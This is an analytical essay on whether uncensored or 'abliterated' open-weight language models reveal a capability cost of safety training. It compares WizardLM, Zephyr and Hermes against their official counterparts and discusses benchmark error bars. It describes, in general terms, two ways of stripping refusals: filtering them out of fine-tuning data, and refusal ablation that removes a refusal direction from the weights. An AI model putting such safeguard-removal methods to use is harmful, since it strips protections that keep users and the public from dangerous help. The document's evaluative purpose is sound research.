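# Uncensored Language Models as Evidence on the Capability Cost of Safety Training

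## What the comparison is meant to measure

An uncensored language model is a version of a chat model that answers requests the original refuses. The originals are open-weight models, which means the developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and change them. People have released uncensored versions since 2023, often claiming that they are smarter than the official model or no worse. Either claim, if true, would bear on an older question in AI safety, which is how much capability a model loses when its developer trains it to be safe. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax.

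### How a chat model comes to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published every stage. The model trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then briefly on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style.

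Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with instruction tuning. People or other models write good responses to a set of prompts, and the base model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step in turning OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. In preference training, which came next, labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to give answers that the second model scored highly. Many later recipes drop the second model and train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The open recipe *Tülu 3* (2024) does this and adds a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards only answers a program can confirm, such as the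 correct result of a mathematics problem.

Safety training is harder to place in this order because it can be a separate stage or part of the data used in other stages. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) treats safety fine-tuning separately from its supervised and preference training. *Tülu 3* mixes safety examples with the rest of its data. Prompts on safety and non-compliance make up 110,983 of the 939,344 used in instruction tuning, about 12%, and a somewhat larger share of those used in preference training. The behavior these examples teach goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. Under "harmless", the paper says that an assistant asked to aid in a dangerous act "should politely refuse".

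Models learn to refuse early in post-training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test to successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the same model after instruction tuning 3.0%, and the finished Instruct model 3.9%. (The base model's other answers were not refusals, but an answer that wanders off the subject gives no harmful help either.) The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 followed a similar pattern, with an average safety score of 93.1 after instruction tuning and 85.5 at the end. Over the same stages, its score on school mathematics rose from 76.2 to 87.6. This rise shows how much else changes while a model learns to refuse, but it doesn't measure safety training's effect on capability, because the later stages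 added a great deal of mathematics.

### The tax as a difference between two models

In 2021 Askell and colleagues raised the worry that an aligned model might be weaker than a raw one. They tested models with and without a mild intervention, a long prompt of fourteen exemplary conversations. Small models wrote worse code with the prompt, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. Ouyang and colleagues then measured the loss of capability, or "alignment tax", from actual training. InstructGPT fell behind GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, a test of common sense and translation from French, but the gap shrank greatly when they mixed pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning. A month later Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported "severe" taxes for small models and an "alignment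 bonus" for the two largest. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the amount of training also mattered, with the tax growing as preference training went further and the reward rose.

The term has a wide and a narrow sense. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts every extra cost of an aligned system, developers' time and computing power included. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates out the performance tax: if the unaligned pretrained model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model scores Z′, lower than Z, the model pays a tax on that capability. The definition used here keeps the subtraction and changes the baseline:

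T = C(counterfactual model) − C(official model)

C is a score on a capability test. The official model is the chat or reasoning model as its developer released it, including safety training. The counterfactual model is the one the developer would have produced by leaving out the safety training and keeping everything else the same. T is positive if safety training lowered the score (a tax) and negative if it raised the score (a bonus).

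The baseline matters because post-training affects much more than safety. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the base GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. A comparison with the base model would attribute that improvement to safety training, along with any damage from the rest of post-training.

T also has to be stated for a particular benchmark, not for a model as a whole, because the same alignment can lower one score and raise another. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), raising the alignment strength from 0 to 2 lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on school mathematics from 82.2 to 65.5 and raised its score on a truthfulness test from 56.4 to 61.1. The alignment covered helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness, so these figures do not isolate the safety tax.

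Almost nobody has observed the formula's first term. As Ettinger and colleagues point out, most open-weight releases include only the final model, without the data and intermediate versions behind it, so an outsider cannot repeat the training with the safety data left out. The developer could, but it would have to repeat a fair part of post-training for a model it does not mean to release. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, post-training took about 9 of the 56 days the model needed on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and the team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings.

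### Stripped models as a natural experiment

When researchers cannot run an experiment, they can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which someone else has changed one factor for some subjects and not for others. In London in the 1850s, for example, two water companies supplied houses on the same streets, and one of them had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. The physician John Snow compared cholera deaths among the two companies' customers. Such a comparison is more convincing the less the two groups differ in other ways.

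A stripped model, meaning an official model whose refusals somebody later removed, looks like half of such an experiment. It has the same architecture as the official model and the same pretraining behind it, and anyone can download both. If it scores higher, the refusals would seem to have been costing something. What the pair delivers, however, is a different subtraction from the one in the definition:

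C(stripped) − C(official) = T + [C(stripped) − C(counterfactual)]

The bracket is zero only if removing refusals gives the same score as never having trained them in. Edit damage, the capability lost in the removal, lowers it, and useful extra training raises it. A stripped model could therefore match the official one either because there is no tax or because edit damage offsets it.

Three kinds of comparison recur in the evidence. An uncensored fine-tune is a model trained on conversations from which the refusals have been deleted. It may start from a base model or an official one, and in either case the new conversations add their own strengths and gaps. A weight edit involves no such conversations. The usual form is refusal ablation, which its users call "abliteration". *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) describes it as removing from the weights a single internal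 direction that separates refused prompts from answered ones. In a leave-out experiment, researchers train the same recipe with and without the safety data, so they can directly observe what the model would have been like without it. This requires an open recipe, a training budget and a decision about whether to replace the missing data, since removing the safety prompts from Tülu 3 leaves it with 12% fewer training examples.

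### The benchmarks

C is nearly always a score on a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. Five benchmarks are used often.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Scoring | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | Share correct; guessing gives 25% | about 14,000 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems that need several steps of arithmetic | Share of final numbers that match the key | 1,319 |
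| HellaSwag | Which of four endings best continues an everyday scene | Share correct, usually after a correction for the length of the endings | about 10,000 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | Multiple choice, by the probabilities the model gives to true and false answers; some studies grade written answers instead | 817 |
| IFEval | Requests with checkable instructions, such as a fixed number of paragraphs | A program checks compliance; often the share of prompts with every instruction met | 541 |

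Unlike the other benchmarks, TruthfulQA is often treated by developers as a test of honesty. Its makers wrote the questions so that larger models would do worse by repeating common falsehoods. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on it about twice as often as GPT-3. If a model's score changes after somebody removes its refusals, the change may therefore reflect alignment as much as ability.

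None of these scores measures ability alone. *Tülu 3* attributes many of the lowest scores in its model comparison to wrongly formatted answers or repetitive errors. Askell and colleagues found that the layout of one word-prediction test affected scores far more than their alignment prompt did. If removing refusals makes a model slightly wordier, a strict marking script can lower its mathematics score even if its mathematical ability is unchanged.

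### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark is also a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats its questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the makers could have used, and asks how far the score is likely to lie from the score on the whole pool. The standard error gives the typical distance. For questions marked right or wrong, with a share s correct out of n, it is

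SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

A model that solves 70% of GSM8K's 1,319 problems has a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,319), or about 1.3 percentage points. Young obtained standard errors between 1.23 and 1.38 points on GSM8K, and about 0.4 on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have far more questions. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(1.3² + 1.3²), or about 1.8 points. By the usual 95% convention, a difference counts only when it exceeds 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points. An official model at 70% and a stripped one at 72% are therefore indistinguishable on those two scores alone.

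But the two models answered the same questions, and the calculation so far throws that away. Some problems are hard for both and some are easy for both, so part of the luck of the draw cancels when one subtracts the scores item by item. Miller gives the paired standard error as

SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r )

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. With r at 0.5 the GSM8K threshold drops from 3.5 points to 2.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared well over a hundred thousand pairs of models and arrived at nearly the same figure as a rule of thumb: the paired error of a difference is about as large as the ordinary error of one score. That holds for models in general, and Wang expects larger reductions for pairs that resemble each other closely, as an official model and its edited copy should.

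Suppose an official model and its stripped version disagree on only 100 of the 1,319 problems, with the official model right on 60 of these and the stripped model on 40. Their scores differ by 1.5 points. If the two results were independent, this difference would not be statistically significant. But the paired standard error is about 0.76 points, so the difference is just significant at the 95% level. A reader who has only the two average scores cannot calculate the paired error.

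Part of the remaining noise comes from the answers, because a model that samples its words at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Averaging several attempts per question reduces this noise. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang puts the smallest difference that can be distinguished from noise at 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

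Small capability losses are still hard to detect. Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, a benchmark needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. TruthfulQA and IFEval have fewer. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 1-point loss would take about 8,700. A model that shows "no significant loss" on GSM8K could easily have lost a point or two. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a table comparing two equally capable models on twenty benchmarks will contain, on average, one "significant" difference.

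According to *evalci* (2026), most published evaluations still report scores without error bars, even though the same model's score can change between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Reported error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

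Leave-out experiments have another source of noise, which adding test questions doesn't remove. They compare models from separate training runs, and two runs of the same recipe can produce models that score differently. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained with and without additional pretraining documents about well-behaved AI. The models trained with the documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average, and the paper named the reshuffled order of the training data as one possible cause. When Wang compared models that differed only in the random seed used for training, one question-answering benchmark showed more statistically significant differences than expected by chance, and HellaSwag showed fewer. An official model and its edited copy come from the same training run, so this source of noise doesn't affect comparisons between them.

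## WizardLM-Uncensored: training on data with the refusals filtered out

The best-known early uncensored models came from Eric Hartford, a machine-learning engineer. In May 2023 he retrained WizardLM, an open chat model, on an edited copy of its training data. WizardLM's developers had fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 70,000 instructions with answers. They generated these with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, then the standard model in ChatGPT, using a procedure they called Evol-Instruct, in which the model rewrote simple instructions into progressively harder ones and then answered them.

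Some of the answers in the WizardLM dataset were refusals. Hartford explained in *Uncensored Models* that ChatGPT declined some requests, its refusals stayed in the dataset, and a model fine-tuned on the dataset learned when to refuse and how to word it. Alpaca, Vicuna and other open chat models of the time picked up refusals in the same way. In Hartford's example from the WizardLM data, a user playing a spy wants help with a harmless puzzle, hiding the words "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success, and ChatGPT declines to assist with espionage.

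WizardLM is therefore an odd test of the alignment tax, because it learned its refusals by imitating another model that OpenAI had safety-trained. Comparing it with an uncensored version could show how much capability it lost by copying those refusals, but not how much a model loses through preference training for safety, which Meta and OpenAI used on their own chat models.

### What Hartford changed

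Hartford deleted as many refusals and biased answers as possible and trained LLaMA on the rest "in exactly the same way that the original model was trained". The resulting WizardLM-Uncensored models had 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Hartford did the same with Wizard-Vicuna, a related chat model.

Many later uncensored models are made by removing the refusals from a finished chat model, which may damage it. WizardLM-Uncensored never learned WizardLM's refusals, so it is an attempt to build the counterfactual model directly. If Hartford's filter had removed every refusal and nothing else, the difference between the two models' scores would measure the capability lost to refusal training, apart from noise between training runs. A weight edit can't isolate that loss because the edit itself may also change the scores.

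The new models could still decline some requests. Hartford warned in the model card for a later version, Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM 33B V1.0 Uncensored*, that LLaMA "has inherent ethical beliefs" and that no model built on it is truly uncensored. This has little effect on the comparison, because the official WizardLM has LLaMA's tendencies too.

### Reasons for making uncensored models

Two of Hartford's four reasons concern who should decide how a model behaves. Hartford thought ChatGPT had a liberal American outlook and argued that other countries, political parties and religions deserve their own models. Hartford also appealed to ownership, writing, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." A third reason is that refusals interfere with legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with murderous characters or asking out of curiosity how a bomb works.

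The remaining reason, "composability", is more technical. Someone who wants to add their own alignment to a model needs one that follows instructions but has no alignment built in. QuixiAI's *WizardLM 30B Uncensored*, the model card for the largest of the first three models, states the same purpose and suggests adding alignment "of any sort" afterwards as a separate component.

Hartford does not list capability among his reasons for removing refusals. The closest reason is that refusals block legitimate uses, such as a novelist's request for a villain's dialogue, but this concerns which requests the model refuses rather than how well it can answer them. Hartford also called OpenAI's alignment "actually pretty good" for general purposes and agreed that public chatbots should resist dangerous questions.

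### How the models came to be called smarter

Others claimed that uncensored models are more capable. Analytics India Magazine's *Uncensored Models Outperform Aligned Language Models* based this claim on the alignment tax. According to the article, reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model lose much of its performance, and OpenAI's GPT-4 paper had described a more accurate and more confident model before that training. Whatever its merits for GPT-4, this argument fits WizardLM badly because neither the original nor Hartford's version was trained with reinforcement learning. WizardLM's developers fine-tuned it on written answers, and Hartford fine-tuned his version on a different set of answers.

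Sellers and distributors of models also tended to list freedom from censorship alongside other advantages. Ollama, whose software runs models on personal computers, recommended Hartford's essay in *Run Llama 2 uncensored locally* (2023) and compared answers from censored and uncensored models. It described one model from the developer Nous Research as having a "lower hallucination rate" and none of OpenAI's censorship. A reader could easily infer that the lack of censorship reduced hallucination, though Ollama did not claim this.

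*The Poison of Alignment* (August 2023) made a better argument for the claim. It reported that refusals in instruction data, which is where WizardLM's came from, lowered a fine-tuned model's scores on reasoning benchmarks, and it likened their effect to poisoning the dataset. This effect is plausible, because an example in which the assistant declines to answer teaches a model nothing about how to solve the problem. If refusals affected WizardLM in this way, Hartford's versions should have scored higher than the official ones.

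### The scores

Most of the scores for Hartford's models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, ran the leaderboard for open-weight models. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes it as a wrapper around testing software from the research group EleutherAI. An automated account called leaderboard-pr-bot copied the leaderboard's figures onto the page of Hartford's 7B model in *Adding Evaluation Results*, and it did the same for many other models.

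WizardLM (2023), the project's README, reports the developers' own scores for the official models. These seem comparable with other testers' scores, although scores from different testers often aren't. The README's four scores for the official 13B are within 0.6 points of the leaderboard scores that leaderboard-pr-bot posted for it. For the official 30B, the README gives 58.8 on MMLU, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) gives 58.7.

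In the table below, the figures for the official 7B and 30B models come from the developers, and all the other figures come from the leaderboard. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official 7B V1.0 | 42.7 | 77.7 | 51.6 | 44.7 | – |
| 7B-Uncensored | 35.42 | 73.08 | 47.87 | 41.49 | 3.26 |
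| Official 13B V1.0 | 52.9 | 80.88 | 57.25 | 50.55 | 13.87 |
| 13B-Uncensored | 43.96 | 76.64 | 50.94 | 46.73 | 2.05 |
| LLaMA-30B (base model) | 58.45 | 84.73 | 61.43 | 42.27 | 14.86 |
| Official 30B V1.0 | 58.8 | 83.3 | 62.5 | 52.4 | – |
| 30B-Uncensored | 56.80 | 82.93 | 60.24 | 51.57 | 12.89 |
| 33B V1.0 Uncensored | 59.36 | 83.84 | 63.65 | 56.80 | 18.65 |

All three of Hartford's first models score below the official model of the same size on every benchmark for which the table has both scores. On MMLU, the 7B is 7.3 points behind, the 13B 8.9 and the 30B 2.0. Sampling error on a test this long would account for only about 1.2 points. Taken at face value, these results mean that the refusals had made WizardLM better, which would be an alignment bonus.

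But the models are different versions. Hartford uploaded Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored* (2023) on 22 May 2023, according to its commit history. TheBloke (2023) uploaded *WizardLM-30B-fp16*, a ready-to-use copy of the official 30B, on 6 June. Hartford had apparently applied the older 70,000-example recipe to a larger LLaMA before there was an official 30B.

The 33B V1.0 Uncensored is a much closer match. (30B and 33B are names for the same size of LLaMA.) Its card describes it as a retraining of the official 30B V1.0 on filtered data, with the same style of prompt. The dataset named in Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-33B-V1.0-Uncensored* is a filtered version of a newer collection of about 196,000 examples. This model scores slightly higher than the official one, by 0.6 points on MMLU, 0.5 on HellaSwag, 1.2 on ARC and 4.4 on TruthfulQA. The first three differences are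 well within sampling error. The TruthfulQA difference is just short of the roughly 4.8 points needed for significance if the two scores are treated as independent, but a paired comparison might well find it significant.

Whether the uncensored model scores above or below the official one depends on which uncensored model one picks. The two at this size are 2.6 points apart on MMLU, further than either is from the official model. Both lack the refusals, so the choice of training data and prompt format evidently mattered at least as much as the filtering. Even the V1.0 pair may differ in more than the filter. The WizardLM developers told users in August 2023 that their data was still under legal review, so outsiders could not check that Hartford had started from exactly the same examples.

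Hartford also made retrained versions of V1.0 with 13 billion parameters. One of them, described in Hugging Face's *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b*, uses similarly filtered data but starts from Llama 2, Meta's next base model, so any gain over the official 13B could come from better pretraining.

The Wizard-Vicuna results are inconclusive. The original 13B scored 79.18 on HellaSwag and 48.88 on MMLU, according to Hugging Face. PromptLayer's *Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored* lists 81.95 and 47.92 for Hartford's version. The HellaSwag gain is larger than sampling error, but the small MMLU loss is within it.

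### Scores that measure something else

The GSM8K column needs more caution than the others. The 30B-Uncensored solved only 12.89% of the problems, but this does not show a large loss of ability, because Hugging Face recorded 14.86% for the LLaMA base model and the difference is within sampling error. The developers' own table gives no GSM8K score for the official 30B.

Leaderboard scores on GSM8K also depended heavily on how the test was set up. The developers reported 77.6% for their 70-billion-parameter WizardLM, while Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* gives the same model 17.97%. Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored scored 14.25% in Cognitive Computations' *Wizard Vicuna 30B Uncensored*, but Hugging Face reports 23.28% for a compressed copy. Compression discards information, so it probably did not improve the model's arithmetic. Since two copies of one model can differ by nine points,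 much of the gap between the 2.05% that leaderboard-pr-bot posted for the 13B-Uncensored and the official 13B's 13.87% may come from the form of the answers.

A model can score respectably on TruthfulQA, where the 33B V1.0 Uncensored made its largest gain, while failing other benchmarks. A compressed copy of the 7B-Uncensored was evidently broken, scoring 24.85 on MMLU and 25.37 on HellaSwag, about what guessing would give. Yet Hugging Face recorded a TruthfulQA score of 50.86 for it, nine points above the working model's. A gain of a few points on TruthfulQA is therefore poor evidence that a model has become more capable.

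At one stage the leaderboard was testing unusable copies of the official models. WizardLM's developers had released "delta weights", the differences between WizardLM's weights and LLaMA's, which users must add to LLaMA to get a working model. In Hugging Face's *Wrong Running Config of WizardLM-13B and WizardLM-30B*, the developers complained that somebody had submitted these files as complete models and asked for the results to be taken down. One commenter noticed that the unusable weights still scored 48.6 on TruthfulQA. Anyone who compared Hartford's models with those entries would have found the uncensored versions far ahead only because the wrong files had been submitted for the official ones.

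### What the filter removed

Even with perfect tests and matching versions, refusals alone would not explain the difference between the models. The programmer Simon Willison examined the filtered dataset in May 2023 in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*. Hartford had named this dataset "unfiltered", meaning free of moralizing. It had 54,974 of the original 70,000 examples, so the filter had removed 15,026, or 21%.

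Willison looked at random samples of the deleted examples and soon found harmless ones. In one, a user asked for the most frequent digit in a text without supplying the text, and the assistant apologized and asked for it. That is a good answer, and it may help a model learn to notice missing information. The filter deleted it because of the apology, as it did any example whose answer contained a phrase from a long list. The list included "I'm sorry," and "I cannot assist", which often introduce refusals, but also "respectful", "morally" and "I am an". Such a filter would delete a job application beginning "I am an experienced nurse", or advice to keep a complaint respectful.

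The sizes of Willison's files suggest that Hartford lost many detailed, useful answers along with the refusals. The deleted examples take up 34 megabytes and the remaining ones 95, which makes the average deleted example about 30% longer than the average one kept. Refusals are usually a sentence or two long, so if the filter had removed mostly refusals, the deleted examples should have been shorter than average. The sizes include the instructions, so long instructions may explain some of the difference. But a list of common phrases will also catch long answers more often than short ones, because they contain more words.

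The model therefore saw fewer refusals, fewer examples in total, and a different mix of the remaining examples. Because the rest of the recipe was unchanged, the smaller dataset also meant fewer training steps. The model also came from a new training run, and Hartford had to resume the 7B run from saved checkpoints because a bug kept the finished model from saving properly. Only the removal of actual refusals bears on whether training on refusals reduces capability. The other changes could account for the first models' low scores even if it does.

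Hartford also wanted to remove bias, but the filter was poorly suited to this because it searched for a list of phrases, which works for finding apologies but not slanted answers in ordinary words. One reader of Hartford's essay asked how anyone could identify biased answers automatically, and whether the method would just replace one bias with another.

For a fairer test, Hartford could have trained LLaMA a third time, on the data left after deleting 15,026 examples at random, ideally ones similar in length to those he filtered out. Because that model and WizardLM-Uncensored would have had the same number of examples, a gap between them would reflect which examples were missing. Replacing each refusal with a proper answer would also have kept the amount of data constant, but the model would then have learned something from the new answers. Developers who later tested the effect of leaving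 safety examples out of their own training data knew which ones they had added for safety, so they did not have to guess from the wording.

### After WizardLM

These models are now of historical interest, and Hartford is better known for the later Dolphin and Samantha series. The official line continued with WizardLM-2. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* lists its results from a later version of the leaderboard, which used different benchmarks, including IFEval and a harder form of MMLU, so the scores can't be compared with those from 2023.

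Hartford's method also became harder to use because it requires the original instruction data, which most developers of open-weight models don't release. People who wanted an uncensored model then had to fine-tune a base model on other data, as was done for Zephyr and Hermes, or remove the refusals from a model already trained to refuse.

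## Zephyr and Hermes: fine-tunes said to beat official chat models

The claim that uncensored models are more capable is strongest when the uncensored fine-tune and the official chat model share a base model, because any difference in their scores must then come from post-training or testing. Two well-known families meet this condition. Hugging Face built Zephyr-7B on Mistral 7B, which is also the base of Mistral's own chat model, Mistral-Instruct. Nous Research built Hermes 3 and the larger Hermes 4 models on Llama 3.1, which is also the base of Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct.

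### Zephyr's "in-built alignment"

The Zephyr claim comes from Hugging Face's model card for *zephyr-7b-beta*, where the developers write that "removing the in-built alignment of these datasets boosted performance" on one benchmark, MT-Bench. They also found the model more helpful, but warn that it is likely to produce problematic text when asked to. MT-Bench consists of 160 questions in eight areas, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10. Zephyr averaged 7.34 and Mistral-Instruct 6.84.

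In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) began with UltraChat, 1.47 million conversations generated by gpt-3.5-turbo. A model trained on all of it made capitalization errors and opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization, filtered out the unwanted responses and kept about 200,000 conversations. Such disclaimers are typical of ChatGPT and have little to do with safety. The filtering also removed about six-sevenths of the data, so a better score could as easily have come from cleaner text as from missing refusals.

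Neither the card nor the paper compares the model with and without the filter. The paper compares four ways of training the model, but these differ in the stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat gave an MT-Bench score of 6.64. One pass of preference training on answers rated by GPT-4 raised it to 7.00, and the released model, which had three passes, scored 7.34. Mistral-Instruct, which the paper lists as having only supervised fine-tuning, scored 6.84. So Zephyr scored slightly below the official model after the same kind of training, and preference training put it ahead. The filter may still have helped, since an unfiltered model might have scored below 6.64, but the lead over Mistral-Instruct is not evidence that it did.

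The lead is also uncertain. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is a plausible guess, each average has a standard error of about 0.2, and two independent averages would need to differ by about 0.55 to be distinguishable, slightly more than the actual gap of 0.50. GPT-4 also rated Zephyr's preference data as well as grading the test, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 is biased towards models distilled from it and towards wordy answers.

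Zephyr's lead is larger on multiple-choice tests, at 7.5 points on ARC, 8.9 on HellaSwag and 6.1 on MMLU. Refusals are unlikely to explain this lead, because the testing software compares the probabilities a model gives to fixed options, so the model can't decline to answer. Training on refusals might still have made Mistral-Instruct less capable overall, but nobody reported how often it refused, so it isn't clear how much safety training it had.

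### Hermes 3 against Llama 3.1 Instruct

Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024), in *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, argue that guardrails belong in the systems around a model, partly because building them into the model can cause a "lobotomization of potential lines of thinking". They trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on a dataset of about 390 million tokens that left out refusals and badly formatted answers and favored conversations generated by the strongest models available. In the model card, *Hermes 3*, Nous Research calls the result "competitive, if not superior" to Meta's Instruct models.

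Unlike the Zephyr paper, the report gives a full set of scores for the official model at each size. Each cell below lists the Hermes 3 score first and the Llama 3.1 Instruct score second.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (admission exams) | 41.26 / 40.49 | 56.18 / 48.26 | 61.84 / 58.60 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 58.11 / 55.12 | 65.53 / 63.40 | 69.45 / 66.04 |
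| HellaSwag | 82.83 / 80.01 | 88.19 / 86.42 | 90.19 / 88.34 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 43.52 / 38.23 | 50.67 / 47.08 | 48.26 / 47.58 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 47.80 / 43.20 | 49.40 / 47.20 | 48.80 / 48.60 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.69 / 53.99 | 63.29 / 59.91 | 65.57 / 64.83 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.05 / 79.71 | 82.95 / 83.67 | 86.24 / 85.40 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 84.95 / 84.01 | 88.04 / 87.76 | 88.93 / 89.52 |
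| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.25 / 81.01 | 84.44 / 83.73 | 85.96 / 84.93 |
| BBH (varied hard reasoning tasks) | 52.94 / 48.83 | 67.82 / 69.24 | 75.37 / 76.25 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.36 / 30.62 | 37.67 / 40.09 | 44.84 / 42.66 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.27 / 8.39 | 8.99 / 8.93 | 8.93 / 9.17 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 77.74 / 77.90 | 83.19 / 85.00 | 86.27 / 86.82 |
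| MMLU | 64.79 / 68.05 | 79.09 / 82.27 | 85.02 / 86.14 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 32.08 / 35.77 | 47.24 / 52.94 | 54.14 / 63.51 |
| MATH, hardest level | 7.48 / 8.91 | 20.80 / 29.24 | 30.85 / 35.98 |
| IFEval | 62.25 / 80.15 | 81.21 / 87.25 | 84.87 / 87.09 |

At each of the three sizes, Hermes wins nine comparisons and loses eight. It consistently leads on AGIEval, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MuSR, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, and consistently trails on academic knowledge, competition mathematics, instruction-following and WinoGrande. The largest gap in either direction is on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, where the 8B model trails by 17.9 points.

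Nous also used ten of the 17 benchmarks to choose which version of each model to release. It saved a copy after each of four passes through the data and released the one with the best combined score on those ten. Hermes leads in 19 of the 30 comparisons on those benchmarks and in 8 of the 21 on the other seven. Picking the best of four copies favors Hermes on the first ten, though it probably doesn't account for all of the difference.

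Scores also varied considerably between saved checkpoints, even though refusals were missing throughout. The 70B checkpoint that Nous released, from the third training pass, scored 81.33 on IFEval. The checkpoint from the fourth pass scored 86.61, nearly matching Meta's model. On TruthfulQA, the 8B model scored 56.43 after supervised fine-tuning and 58.69 after preference training, so preference training accounted for nearly half of its lead.

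Tests elsewhere were less favorable to Hermes. In Interconnects' *On Nous Hermes 3 and classifying a "frontier model"*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) noticed that the Llama scores in Nous's table were far below those Meta had published. Accenture's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* lists 73.0 on MMLU and 48.3 on MMLU-Pro, where Nous obtained 68.05 and 35.77. Lambert traced the discrepancy to the testing software, since Nous had used EleutherAI's public version and Meta its own modified one. In Ai2's own tests, the 8B Hermes was "substantially behind" Llama 3.1 Instruct. Ai2 makes competing models, and Lambert added that using a different software setup doesn't make Ai2's figures definitive.

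None of this rules out an alignment tax on Llama 3.1 Instruct. According to Interconnects, Meta's post-training concentrated on code and reasoning, while the Hermes data were more general. Safety training could therefore have reduced the Meta model's capabilities, with the rest of post-training more than making up for the loss. To isolate the effect, Nous would have had to train a second Hermes with the refusals left in, and the report describes no such run.

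### Hermes 4 and its refusal rates

The Hermes 3 report has no refusal rates, but *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced RefusalBench, a test with 166 prompts in 32 categories of request that leading models usually decline. Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether each response is a refusal. Higher scores mean fewer refusals, except in three categories, including suicide and human trafficking, where refusals earn points. Hermes 4 405B scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering and 43.2 when it didn't, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7.

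For this generation, though, Nous published no capability scores for Llama 3.1 Instruct. Of the official models in its tables, only Alibaba's Qwen3 14B shares a base with a Hermes model, the smallest Hermes 4.

| Benchmark | Hermes 4 14B, reasoning | Qwen3 14B, reasoning | Hermes 4 14B, no reasoning | Qwen3 14B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench | 74.3 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 23.4 |
| MMLU | 84.1 | 84.7 | 79.2 | 81.5 |
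| MMLU-Pro | 74.3 | 77.5 | 61.9 | 70.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.2 | 62.0 | 39.0 | 53.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 55.4 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 28.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.5 | 61.2 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| IFEval | 74.8 | 91.6 | 78.8 | 92.1 |
| MuSR | 66.8 | 66.2 | 52.5 | 56.4 |
| EQBench3 (emotional understanding) | 77.2 | 74.8 | 58.0 | 69.7 |

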